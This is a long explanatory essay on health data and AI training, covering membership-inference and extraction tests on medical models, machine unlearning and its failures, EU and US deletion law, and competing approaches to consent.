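Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular person's data were in a model's training set. The tester typically gives the model that person's record and checks whether the model performs better on it than on records it has never seen. A successful test can be harmful even if it reveals nothing else. For example, if a model was trained only on infertility patients, learning that someone's data were in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

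An extraction test checks whether someone can get the actual training data out of the model, for example by giving it the start of a record and asking it to continue. The results can be hard to interpret because a good medical model should often guess correctly without having memorised the record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. Predicting tuberculosis from those symptoms is good medicine, but a model has memorised data if it predicts tuberculosis from high blood pressure and knee pain because a patient with that history had the disease in the training data.

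Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a way to distinguish memorisation from general learning. They trained a model on the coded hospital records of 228,508 patients and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. The label was unrelated to health, so the model could predict it only by memorising it. For patients in the training data, the model's AUROC was 0.549, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For other patients it was 0.500. To check the method, they also overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

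They then tried to extract a diagnosis of depression from a similar model without the labels. They gave it just enough of each patient's record to be unique, left out the diagnosis, and generated 20 continuations. The best version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had it, 16.8% for comparable patients it had never seen, and 11% for training patients who didn't have it. An attacker would therefore have learned very little from a "depression" result. But the prompts were deliberately short, so the test doesn't rule out leaks to someone who knows more about the patient.

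Tonekaboni and colleagues tested another model trained on the same public collection of hospital records. Their membership inference test found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training set. The model never reached their threshold for revealing a sensitive diagnosis when given only a patient's age. It sometimes did when given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, but much of this was probably ordinary medical prediction.

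### Clinical notes and heart recordings

Models trained on free text have leaked far more. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospital system. When they prompted it with parts of those records, its 10,000 outputs reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Some of the names may have been doctors'. The researchers deliberately left the identifiers in to measure what the model would retain, so a hospital that removed them before training should see far fewer reproduced.

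Removing identifiers would not have solved the problem. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes. They found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse or a family bereavement. Stopping the training early would not have been enough either, because memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

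An attacker would already need to know a good deal. With a prompt of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), about 2% of the model's outputs matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original, and with 500 tokens, 28% did. But 7% of outputs from the longer prompts matched even before the model had trained on these records, presumably because clinical notes contain many stock phrases.

The closest results to Petra's watch concern ECGs. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, trained four kinds of model on each of five public ECG collections and tested whether an attacker could tell whose data had been used. They set the test to wrongly flag about 1% of people whose data had not been used. In one attack, the attacker could see the list of numbers that the model computes from each ECG. On a collection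 from 15 people, this attack recognised every member tested for two of the four kinds of model. On a collection from 139 people, it recognised between 6% and 28% of members tested.

These figures probably overstate the risk to individuals. Wang and colleagues took their outsiders from different collections, so the models may partly have recognised the recording equipment instead of the person. The test group of 15 people is also far too small to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. But the pattern is consistent with the results from Stibbe and colleagues' overtrained model, since a model trained on few people is more likely to reveal that their data was used. A hospital's small study could therefore pose a greater risk to Petra than a company's model trained on a million users.

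The two tests can also work together. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) attacked models that fill gaps in measurements over time. Their guesses about sensitive traits had a precision of 78% in general, and 90% when they used a membership test to help predict where guessing would work.

### Exact unlearning with shards

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. It is exact if the resulting model is the same as one trained without those data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch without them, but a company that receives deletion requests every day cannot retrain a large model every day.

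In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". For an app with 10,000 users, it would work like this:

1. The company divides the users at random into 20 shards of 500 and records who is in which.

2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so Petra's data affect only one of the 20 models.

3. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

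4. When Petra withdraws, the company deletes her records and retrains her shard's model on the other 499 users. The remaining 19 models stay as they are.

One deletion therefore requires 5% of the work of a full retraining. If the company handles ten requests together, some will probably fall in the same shard. Each shard has a 0.95 chance of being unaffected by any given request, so the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8, which is 40% of the work. With 100 requests, the company would have to retrain nearly all 20 shards, and sharding would save almost no work.

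Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The company trains each shard's model on one portion of the data at a time and saves a copy of the model before each portion. If Petra's data was in the last portion, the company can go back to the copy saved just before it and retrain on only that portion, without her data.

The company must put all of a user's data in the same shard. If it distributed Petra's 365 nights at random, they would end up in every shard, and her withdrawal would require retraining everything. It also has to set this up before training, so SISA can't help with a model that was already trained without it.

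The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from fewer people. Suppose four of the 10,000 users have a rare hormonal disorder. At least 16 of the 20 models will have no examples of it in their training data, and they can outvote those that do. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but makes this problem worse.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model to try to bring it close to what retraining without Petra's records would have produced. One method changes the parameters so that the model predicts her records less well, while continuing to train it on other people's data so that it stays useful. Another estimates how much her records changed the parameters and reverses that change. Either can take a small fraction of the time needed for full retraining.

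The best way to check that deleted data no longer affects a model is to retrain the model without that data and compare the two, but this is the expense the company was trying to avoid. Researchers make the comparison on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. A company can also test whether the model still reveals that the deleted records were used in training (a membership test) or reproduces their contents (an extraction test), and confirm that the model still works for everyone else.

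Passing such a test may not show that unlearning worked. In Stibbe and colleagues' full-size model, the random labels were barely detectable even before unlearning. The company should therefore first show that its test can detect the data in the original model. It should also check that the model hasn't become unusually bad at predicting Petra's nights, because anyone who has her data could then tell that she asked for deletion.

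Information that seems to have been removed from a model can also return. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tried several methods of removing a set of facts from language models. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

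Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered unlearned information without any retraining. They used quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely and which developers often use to fit a model on a phone. After unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Rounding the parameters to four bits raised this to 83%, probably because unlearning changes the parameters very little. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.53 to 0.46 and the phone version stores only multiples of 0.25, both values become 0.50 and the change disappears.

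Both studies used general text rather than health records, and newer methods may do better. But for now, a company that uses approximate unlearning should not tell Petra that her data are gone. It can tell her which tests it ran, including those on the compressed version it puts on phones.

### Copies and derived models

By the time Petra withdraws, her records may also be in a backup, with a contractor, and on the computers of researchers who downloaded a dataset. The company can delete the backup and tell the contractor to delete its copy, but it may have to rely on the researchers' promises to delete theirs.

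A hospital that deletes one version of a patient's note from the training set may remove much less than it thinks if near-copies remain. Doctors often create such copies by pasting an old note into a new one and changing a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that language models assemble memories from similar passages as well as identical ones. A slightly altered copy can add up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact one.

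A company may be unable to replace every copy of a trained model. If it has installed a sleep model on a million watches, an update can replace most of the copies, but not those on watches that never go online. If it has published the model's parameters, it cannot recall them. Other developers may have fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further for a new task, and their versions retain what the original learned.

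Li and colleagues measured this inheritance in Meditron, a medical language model, by comparing the passages it could reproduce before and after fine-tuning. With long prompts, 87% of the passages from clinical guidelines were common to both versions, and with shorter prompts, 62% to 72% were. These were guidelines rather than patients' records, but there is no obvious reason a memorised patient note would disappear more easily.

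A company that wants to honour withdrawals therefore needs to record which data trained each model, as O'Dea and colleagues plan to do, and which other models were built from that model. Without these records, it may not know which developers to tell about a withdrawal.

### What EU law requires

Under the GDPR, Petra can withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must then stop any processing that depended on it. Training finished before she withdrew remains lawful. She can also have her data erased if the company has no other legal ground for keeping them. Exceptions include research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, so the hospital may be able to keep some records that the watch company must delete. The company must also tell everyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

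Whether these rights apply to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is plainly not anonymous.

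For other models, regulators must decide case by case whether the model is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain that data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company has to provide evidence that the model is anonymous. The EDPB includes membership inference among the risks.

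Li and colleagues' model, which reproduced patients' names, would clearly fail this test. Stibbe and colleagues' model is harder to judge. The average score for detecting patients was close to guessing, but a regulator would want to know whether a few patients were much easier to detect than the rest.

If Petra's data remain in the model after she has withdrawn her explicit consent, the company will struggle to find a legal ground for continuing to use the model. That conclusion goes beyond the opinion, which leaves out the special rules for health data. The EDPB mentions unlearning only briefly, as something companies might offer people who show that a model has reproduced their data, and does not say which methods are good enough.

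The EDPB is more specific about models whose training was unlawful from the start, for example because the company never had valid consent. Regulators can fine the company or order it to erase some or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. They can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Another company that uses the model should check whether its developer obtained the data lawfully. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier violation should not affect it.

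Courts have since disagreed, in copyright cases, about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which its chatbot could reproduce in response to simple prompts. Neither court interpreted the GDPR, and both decisions were open to appeal. The Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's, since both emphasize what someone can extract from the model.

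### US orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than European regulators in one respect, by making companies destroy models. It first did so in 2019, in its order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The next case, in 2021, was against the photo app Everalbum. The FTC alleged that Everalbum promised to delete users' content when they deactivated their accounts but kept it indefinitely, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*. The company had to delete that content and the models it had developed with improperly obtained content.

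The best-known health case is Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, for children as young as eight. It recorded what they ate, their activity and their weight. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, which let them join without a parent. Hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and could still use the app. WW and its subsidiary agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the illegally collected data, unless they got a parent's consent to keep them. They also had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm they had developed even partly with the children's data, and to confirm this under oath.

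Orders in 2023 against the education platform Edmodo, the doorbell-camera company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had similar terms. Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had built from them. This deals with some of the copies held outside the company.

The most recent case, which ended differently, began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, despite its own privacy policy. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the proposed order of 30 March prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the order includes no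 fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai nevertheless confirmed in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. It did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

Deleting a model removes everyone's influence from that copy. But these deletion orders apply to companies that broke the law, so they would not help Petra if she had given valid consent and later changed her mind. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives her the right to have her records deleted, including by companies that received them, but it does not mention trained models. Since January 2025, California law has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, but the law does not specify how a company should delete that information.

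Suing is also difficult. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) describes *Dinerstein v. Google*, in which a patient sued after a Chicago hospital gave Google years of de-identified records to train a predictive algorithm. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because he had not shown a sufficiently concrete harm.

### Does one record among millions matter?

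A company might reply that this effort achieves almost nothing. In a model trained on a million people, each person has on average one millionth of the influence. Petra's sleep score would be the same without her data, and so would everyone else's. Retraining takes money and electricity that the company could use to make the product safer. The tests on large health-record models support this argument, since they found little or no memorisation. If the company trained with differential privacy and a low ε, it can prove that Petra's influence is small.

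The argument holds for a typical user, but people with unusual data are more at risk. A model can learn what an ordinary night's sleep looks like from thousands of similar nights without retaining any one of them. But if only three users have a certain heart condition, each supplies about a third of the model's data on it, and their details may be all the model can learn about it. These users are also easier to identify and often have more to lose if they are identified.

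Direct evidence that health models memorise their training data is still limited. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* describes a model that creates artificial brain scans. The healthy anatomy in these scans differed clearly from the training scans, but the tumours resembled the real ones more closely, probably because each tumour has an unusual shape and position. The paper concludes that the model had not memorised its training data overall, but notes that there is no standard way to decide this.

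Tonekaboni and colleagues looked for the same effect in patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. They flagged two cases in which the model predicted a sensitive condition. But in one of them the rare code was dependence on sedatives, which already implies substance abuse, so the model could have made the prediction without memorisation. They argue that patients over 85, about 5% of the collection, also need separate checks because they are easier to identify. This is a good reason to test small groups separately, but it does not show that their data leak.

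Withdrawal can also hurt the people who stay. If two of the three users with a heart condition leave, the model may work less well for the third. This harm does not justify keeping someone's data against her will, but the company could explain the problem and ask more people with the condition to take part.

Petra may also want to withdraw for a reason unrelated to leaks, such as not wanting to help build a product that the company licenses to insurers. That her contribution is small doesn't answer this objection, because the company could say the same to each of its million users, whose data together produced the whole model.

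For most users, replacing the model on a schedule would be a reasonable compromise. Every six months, the company could train a new model from scratch, using only the records of people who still consent, and then retire the old one. The new model must not start from the old one's parameters or learn from its outputs, or some of the influence of Petra's records could carry over. Her records would then affect the model for months instead of indefinitely, and the company would not need to retrain for every request. It would have to act sooner if tests showed that the current model could reveal her data. When she taps "withdraw", the company could give her a date by which it will retire the last model trained on her records.

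## Should some uses be allowed or forbidden whatever the user agrees to?

Some laws already forbid or allow certain uses of health data without relying on the user's consent. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, forbids companies to sell people's health data even if they agree. From 2029, an EU regulation will let researchers and companies apply to use health records, including data from wellness apps, without anyone asking each person first. People in this debate disagree about how much a person's agreement can authorise and who should decide the rest, but few want to abolish consent.

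### Repairing consent

One group wants to make consent work better, as Welzel and colleagues hope to do with their shared consent platform. The best argument for this is that people differ, and only Petra knows whether she minds sharing her data with a drug company more than with a university. People also tend to want to be asked. In a survey that Welzel and colleagues cite, 88% preferred an opt-in system and 12% an opt-out one. Asking need not end research either, since 79% of Germans in another survey said they would share anonymised data for it.

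The usual reply is that nobody can do this for every organisation that holds their data. The law professor Daniel Solove writes on the TeachPrivacy blog that after 25 years of studying privacy he still does not know enough to make thoughtful choices about his own. He would have to question a company's engineers and review its algorithms, training data and data-transfer agreements, then do the same for thousands of other companies. A shared platform would cut the number of requests but not make any of them easier to judge. Zeng and colleagues conclude that broad, dynamic and tiered consent each leave part of the problem unsolved.

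### Solove's murky consent

Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, argues that most consent to data use is a fiction and that attempts to improve it can backfire. Under the common American approach, a company posts a notice and treats people who do not opt out as having agreed. Hardly anyone believes these people have really agreed, so the company has some reason to be careful. Solove prefers the European approach, which requires a clear "yes", in some ways, but worries that a recorded "yes" makes companies feel entitled to do more, even if people clicked only to get rid of a pop-up.

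Solove would therefore keep consent but let it authorise only "a very restricted and weak license to use data". A company relying on it would have four duties:

- It must obtain consent without manipulation, and by more demanding methods when the risk is higher.
- It must not use data in ways that defeat people's reasonable expectations.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

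Solove applies the second duty to AI training. If people would not reasonably expect a company to train on their data, adding a sentence to the privacy notice would not be enough to allow it, even if they clicked to accept the notice. Petra's tap would also not allow her watch company to license a fertility model to insurers, because that would probably breach the last three duties.

Solove gives two reasons not to drop consent altogether. Some people gladly trade data for discounts or free services, and without consent the government would have to rule on almost every use of data. The model here is product safety. American regulators keep ineffective medicines and unsafe cars off the market, but people can still choose a drug with serious side effects or ride a motorcycle.

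Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, replies that Solove gives up too early on getting proper consent. Some American courts already examine online contracts from the customer's point of view. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything on the page and behind its links. Elvy would apply similar tests to privacy consent whatever the risk, partly because it is unclear where Solove's "high risk" begins. Such tests would catch many bad consent screens, but they only establish whether Petra had a fair chance to see the terms. Solove's main point is that she could not judge the terms even if she read them.

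Solove also makes the duties vague on purpose. He wants using data to feel "like walking a minefield", with regulators deciding case by case. A large company can pay lawyers to advise it, but a small clinic might abandon a useful project. Reasonable expectations can also shift. If every watch company trains AI on its customers' records, customers will come to expect it, and only the duties of loyalty and reasonable risk will still restrict the practice.

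### Consent as a waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Manson and O'Neill explain consent as a way of waiving other people's obligations. Surgeons, like everyone else, are obliged not to cut people open. A patient who consents to an operation waives that obligation for one purpose, but the surgeon's other obligations, such as using clean instruments, remain. How much the surgeon must explain depends on what the patient is waiving. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, gives the example of open-heart surgery, which calls for a different standard of consent than taking a pulse.

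On this view, Petra can waive the company's duty to keep her cycle dates confidential so that the hospital can study them, but both must still be honest and keep the dates secure. The argument also explains why relying on consent is a problem where the law requires little else. If a company owes Petra no confidentiality to begin with, she has nothing to waive by tapping to agree, and asking her to do so gives her no protection.

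Manson and O'Neill also doubt that classifying information as "private" or "genetic", for example, helps much, and focus instead on what people do with it. BetterHelp's sharing of email addresses with Facebook supports their view.

However, the waiver account does not settle which obligations a person may waive. A separate argument, about fairness or pressure, is needed to decide whether Petra should be able to let an insurer base the price of her policy on her pulse. According to the review, the book contains almost no case studies, so it is hard to tell how Manson and O'Neill would decide such a case. Critics add that Petra's waiver counts only because her choices deserve respect, which brings back the appeal to autonomy that Manson and O'Neill try to play down.

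### Contextual integrity

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a person it concerns, a type of information and terms on which the information moves. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may share their details with a specialist but would be shocked if the doctor sold those details to a marketing company. The information is the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms are different.

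Nissenbaum uses the theory to explain why consent seems to work in hospitals, even though patients rarely grasp the details there either. They sign because they trust doctors' training, licensing and professional codes, and trust the system to serve their welfare. Online, the consent agreement has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". Better notices cannot fix this, because a complete notice is too long to understand and a short one leaves out the details that matter, such as who the business partners are. Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox.

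Applying the theory to a new technology takes two steps. The first is to find the most similar established setting and check whether the new data flow follows its norms. If it does not, the second is to ask whether the flow still serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. Suppose a period tracker most resembles a visit to a gynaecologist. Sending cycle dates to an advertising firm breaks that setting's norms and does nothing for anyone's health. Sending them to a hospital study may also break the norms, but it could pass the second step.

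*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis) argues that contextual integrity would work badly as a legal rule. Each step requires judgement, and the party with more money and experience will usually be better at exploiting this in court. A company could argue, for example, that its period tracker resembles a paper diary or a shop rather than a clinic. Diamantis predicts that companies would slowly win a narrower definition of privacy, even before neutral judges. This remains a forecast because privacy statutes still mostly rely on notice and choice. Diamantis also concedes that the other theories may be worse.

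Sensor data raise another difficulty. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) points out that raw signals, such as motion readings and GPS coordinates, seem to have no meaning of their own, so the norms of a setting do not apply to them. For example, no established norm covers a change in Petra's pulse until a model infers from it that she is pregnant.

Both objections are weaker if legislators rather than judges apply the theory, because legislators can settle the comparison in advance, for example by making period trackers follow the same confidentiality rules as clinics.

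### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) does something like this on a large scale. It sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which will help doctors read patients' records across borders and will also open health data to secondary use. For secondary use, a public body's permission takes the place of each person's consent:

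1. Organisations that hold health data must list their datasets and supply them on request. They include hospitals and makers of wellness apps, though firms with fewer than ten employees are generally exempt. Petra's watch company would probably have to take part.

2. A researcher, public authority or company applies to a national health data access body, stating the purpose and the data needed.

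3. The access body normally has three months to decide. It provides anonymised data unless the applicant shows that only coded data will do.

4. The applicant analyses the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what users do. Users may take out only results that contain no personal data.

5. The applicant must publish the results within 18 months of finishing.

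Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. Only public bodies may use the data for public health, policy-making and official statistics. Others may apply to use it for teaching, improving care and scientific research. According to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, research includes developing new products and training, testing and evaluating algorithms. A company could therefore train a commercial model on the data if the work was meant to benefit patients or health professionals. Before taking the model away, the company would have to convince the access body that it contained no personal data, which is hard to check if the model may have memorised some training records.

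Article 54 forbids using these data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums. It also forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products, such as tobacco and weapons. The hospital could therefore apply to study Petra's sleep, but an advertiser or an insurer setting premiums could not. These limits apply only to data obtained through a permit. If Petra gives her records directly to an insurer, she has to rely on other laws.

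She may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may reverse that choice later. Her choice applies only to permits issued afterwards, so existing projects can keep using her data. Countries may let public bodies override an opt-out for important public purposes if those bodies cannot get the data another way in time. The regulation does not require countries to offer a narrower choice, such as allowing universities but refusing companies. Countries may, however, add safeguards for genetic data and data from wellness apps.

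None of this is available yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* records that the regulation entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. Most rules on secondary use, including those for wellness apps, start on 26 March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical-trial data follow in 2031. Officials are still writing the detailed rules. Macdonald's *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU settled how patients and health professionals will prove their identity when records cross borders for treatment. For secondary use, TEHDAS2, a European project that helps countries prepare, has drafted non-binding guidance on permitted and prohibited purposes. ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk* reports that Europe still needs pilots, training and tools to carry out the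 new duties.

### How many people opt out, and who fails to opt in

Experience elsewhere suggests that most people will not opt out. In England, patients can stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. Fewer than 3% had done so by the spring of 2021. After the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records, more than a million people opted out in one month, and the share rose to about 5%. In Australia, about 10% of people refused a national electronic health record before the deadline in early 2019, though its main purpose was care.

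A low opt-out rate does not show that everyone else approves. The English figures nearly doubled once the scheme was in the news.

Opt-in systems can leave out a large part of the population. De Man and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. In the only study that used both methods, 21% of people agreed when they had to opt in, and about 96% stayed in when they were included by default and could opt out. The average consent rate across the opt-in studies was much higher, at 84%. People who opted in were more often men and tended to have more education and higher incomes.

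A randomised trial by Junghans and colleagues (2005) shows that asking patients to opt in rather than opt out can change who takes part in a study. The researchers invited 510 patients with angina, a type of chest pain. Half were contacted only if they replied to say they were willing, and the other half were contacted unless they declined. In the opt-in group, 38% took part, compared with 50% in the opt-out group. The opt-in participants were also healthier, as 9% had limited physical function, compared with 20% of the opt-out participants. Taking part meant attending a clinic, which takes more effort than sharing a record, so the effect on data sharing alone may be smaller.

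Researchers cannot easily correct for this bias in advance, because its direction varies. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records and found differences between those who agreed and those who did not, but no consistent direction.

### What the missing records do to a model

Suppose that 10,000 women use Petra's app, 1,000 of whom have irregular cycles, and the company asks them to opt in to model training. If 40% of the women with regular cycles agree but only 10% of the others do, the training set will include 3,600 women with regular cycles and 100 with irregular ones. Women with irregular cycles would then make up 2.7% of the training set, although they are 10% of users. If the company instead included everyone by default, and 5% of the women with regular cycles and 15% of the others opted out, women with irregular cycles would make up 9% of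 the training set.

The company may not notice the result. Suppose the finished model is wrong by one day on average for women with regular cycles and by five days for the others. Its average error would be 1.1 days when tested on the women who opted in, but 1.4 days across all users. Counting each of the 100 women four times would restore their share of the data, but it would not add any information about cycles missing from the data.

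How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues report that skin-diagnosis systems trained mostly on light-skinned people are less accurate on darker skin, so leaving groups out of the data can clearly harm them. But consent did not cause that imbalance, and little research examines both who agrees to share data and how well the resulting model works for those who refused. Opt-out data can also be biased, because records contain little about people who cannot afford a doctor or a smartwatch, whatever the consent rule.

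### Committees, cooperatives and trusts

Ethics committees have long allowed some research without consent. Under the US Common Rule, a committee may waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not harm people's rights or welfare. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of work on environmental exposures, describes minimal risk as no greater than the risks of everyday life. *Sharing and Reuse of Sensitive Data and Samples* describes a similar exception in British law, which lets researchers use anonymised samples of stored tissue without specific consent on certain conditions. A waiver makes sense for a study of 100,000 old records whose subjects have moved or died, but it is harder to justify for an app that can easily message its users.

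A data access committee, which approves studies under broad consent, may interpret people's consent more broadly than they did. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, examines UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers. Barn argues that the leaflets presented health research as being about disease and treatment, while the approved projects included studies by insurance companies and firms that sell genetic tests to consumers. In Barn's view, some of these uses broke the terms of consent. Commercial access was always part of the scheme, so the argument depends on what volunteers could reasonably have understood by "health-related research". If the committee published each decision with its reasons, volunteers could at least object.

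In a data cooperative, the people who supply the data also control the organisation. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss example, hold their records in personal accounts, decide which projects may use them and elect the people who run the cooperative. In a data trust, trustees manage the data and have a legal duty to act for the members. Either could bargain with a watch company in a way that Petra alone cannot. But the company would still hold its own copy of her data, and cooperatives need members with the time to run them. If the members vote on common rules, a minority may have to accept uses it dislikes or leave.

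### Loyalty and bans on sale

A duty of loyalty, the third of Solove's duties, would let the company keep the data but require it to act in Petra's interest. The company could use her cycle dates to improve her predictions, but not to sell fertility tests to her when she was most anxious. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) object that directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the conduct that loyalty to users forbids. A statute could give users priority, but a company that relies on advertising revenue would then have to change its business.

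Outright bans are easier to enforce, because a regulator applying Maryland's law has to establish only whether the company sold Petra's data, not what she understood. A ban would also be popular. Selvarajah's *Who Knows?* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 92% of patients opposed the sale of health data and only 20% said they knew who had access to theirs.

A ban on selling health data would make some people worse off, such as a user who would happily exchange her step count for a free app. It can also fail to prevent the harm, because a large company can keep the data and charge advertisers to reach "women who may be pregnant" without handing over any records. This favours companies big enough to run their own advertising business. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) avoids this problem by forbidding particular uses, whoever holds the data, but only for data obtained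 through its permits.

Each arrangement puts the costs on different people:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opting in to each use | The user | Users, in time; researchers, in lost data; groups missing from the data, in worse predictions |
| Weak consent with duties of loyalty and care | The company first, then regulators and courts | Companies, in legal uncertainty; users harmed before a regulator acts |
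| EHDS permits with an opt-out | A public access body | People who would refuse but never hear of the scheme; organisations that prepare the data |
| Waiver by an ethics committee | The committee | People who would have refused |
| Data cooperative | The members | Members who do the work, and those who are outvoted |
| Ban on sale | The legislature | Companies that lose income, and users who must pay for apps that were free |

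Using people's data without asking is easier to defend when they share in the benefit. A study that finds a drug's side effects helps future patients, possibly including the people whose records it used. A company that trains a sleep model on EHDS data must publish its results, but the regulation does not require it to offer the resulting product cheaply, or at all, in the countries that supplied the data. Petra could contribute seven years of records to the model and be unable to afford the watch that uses it.
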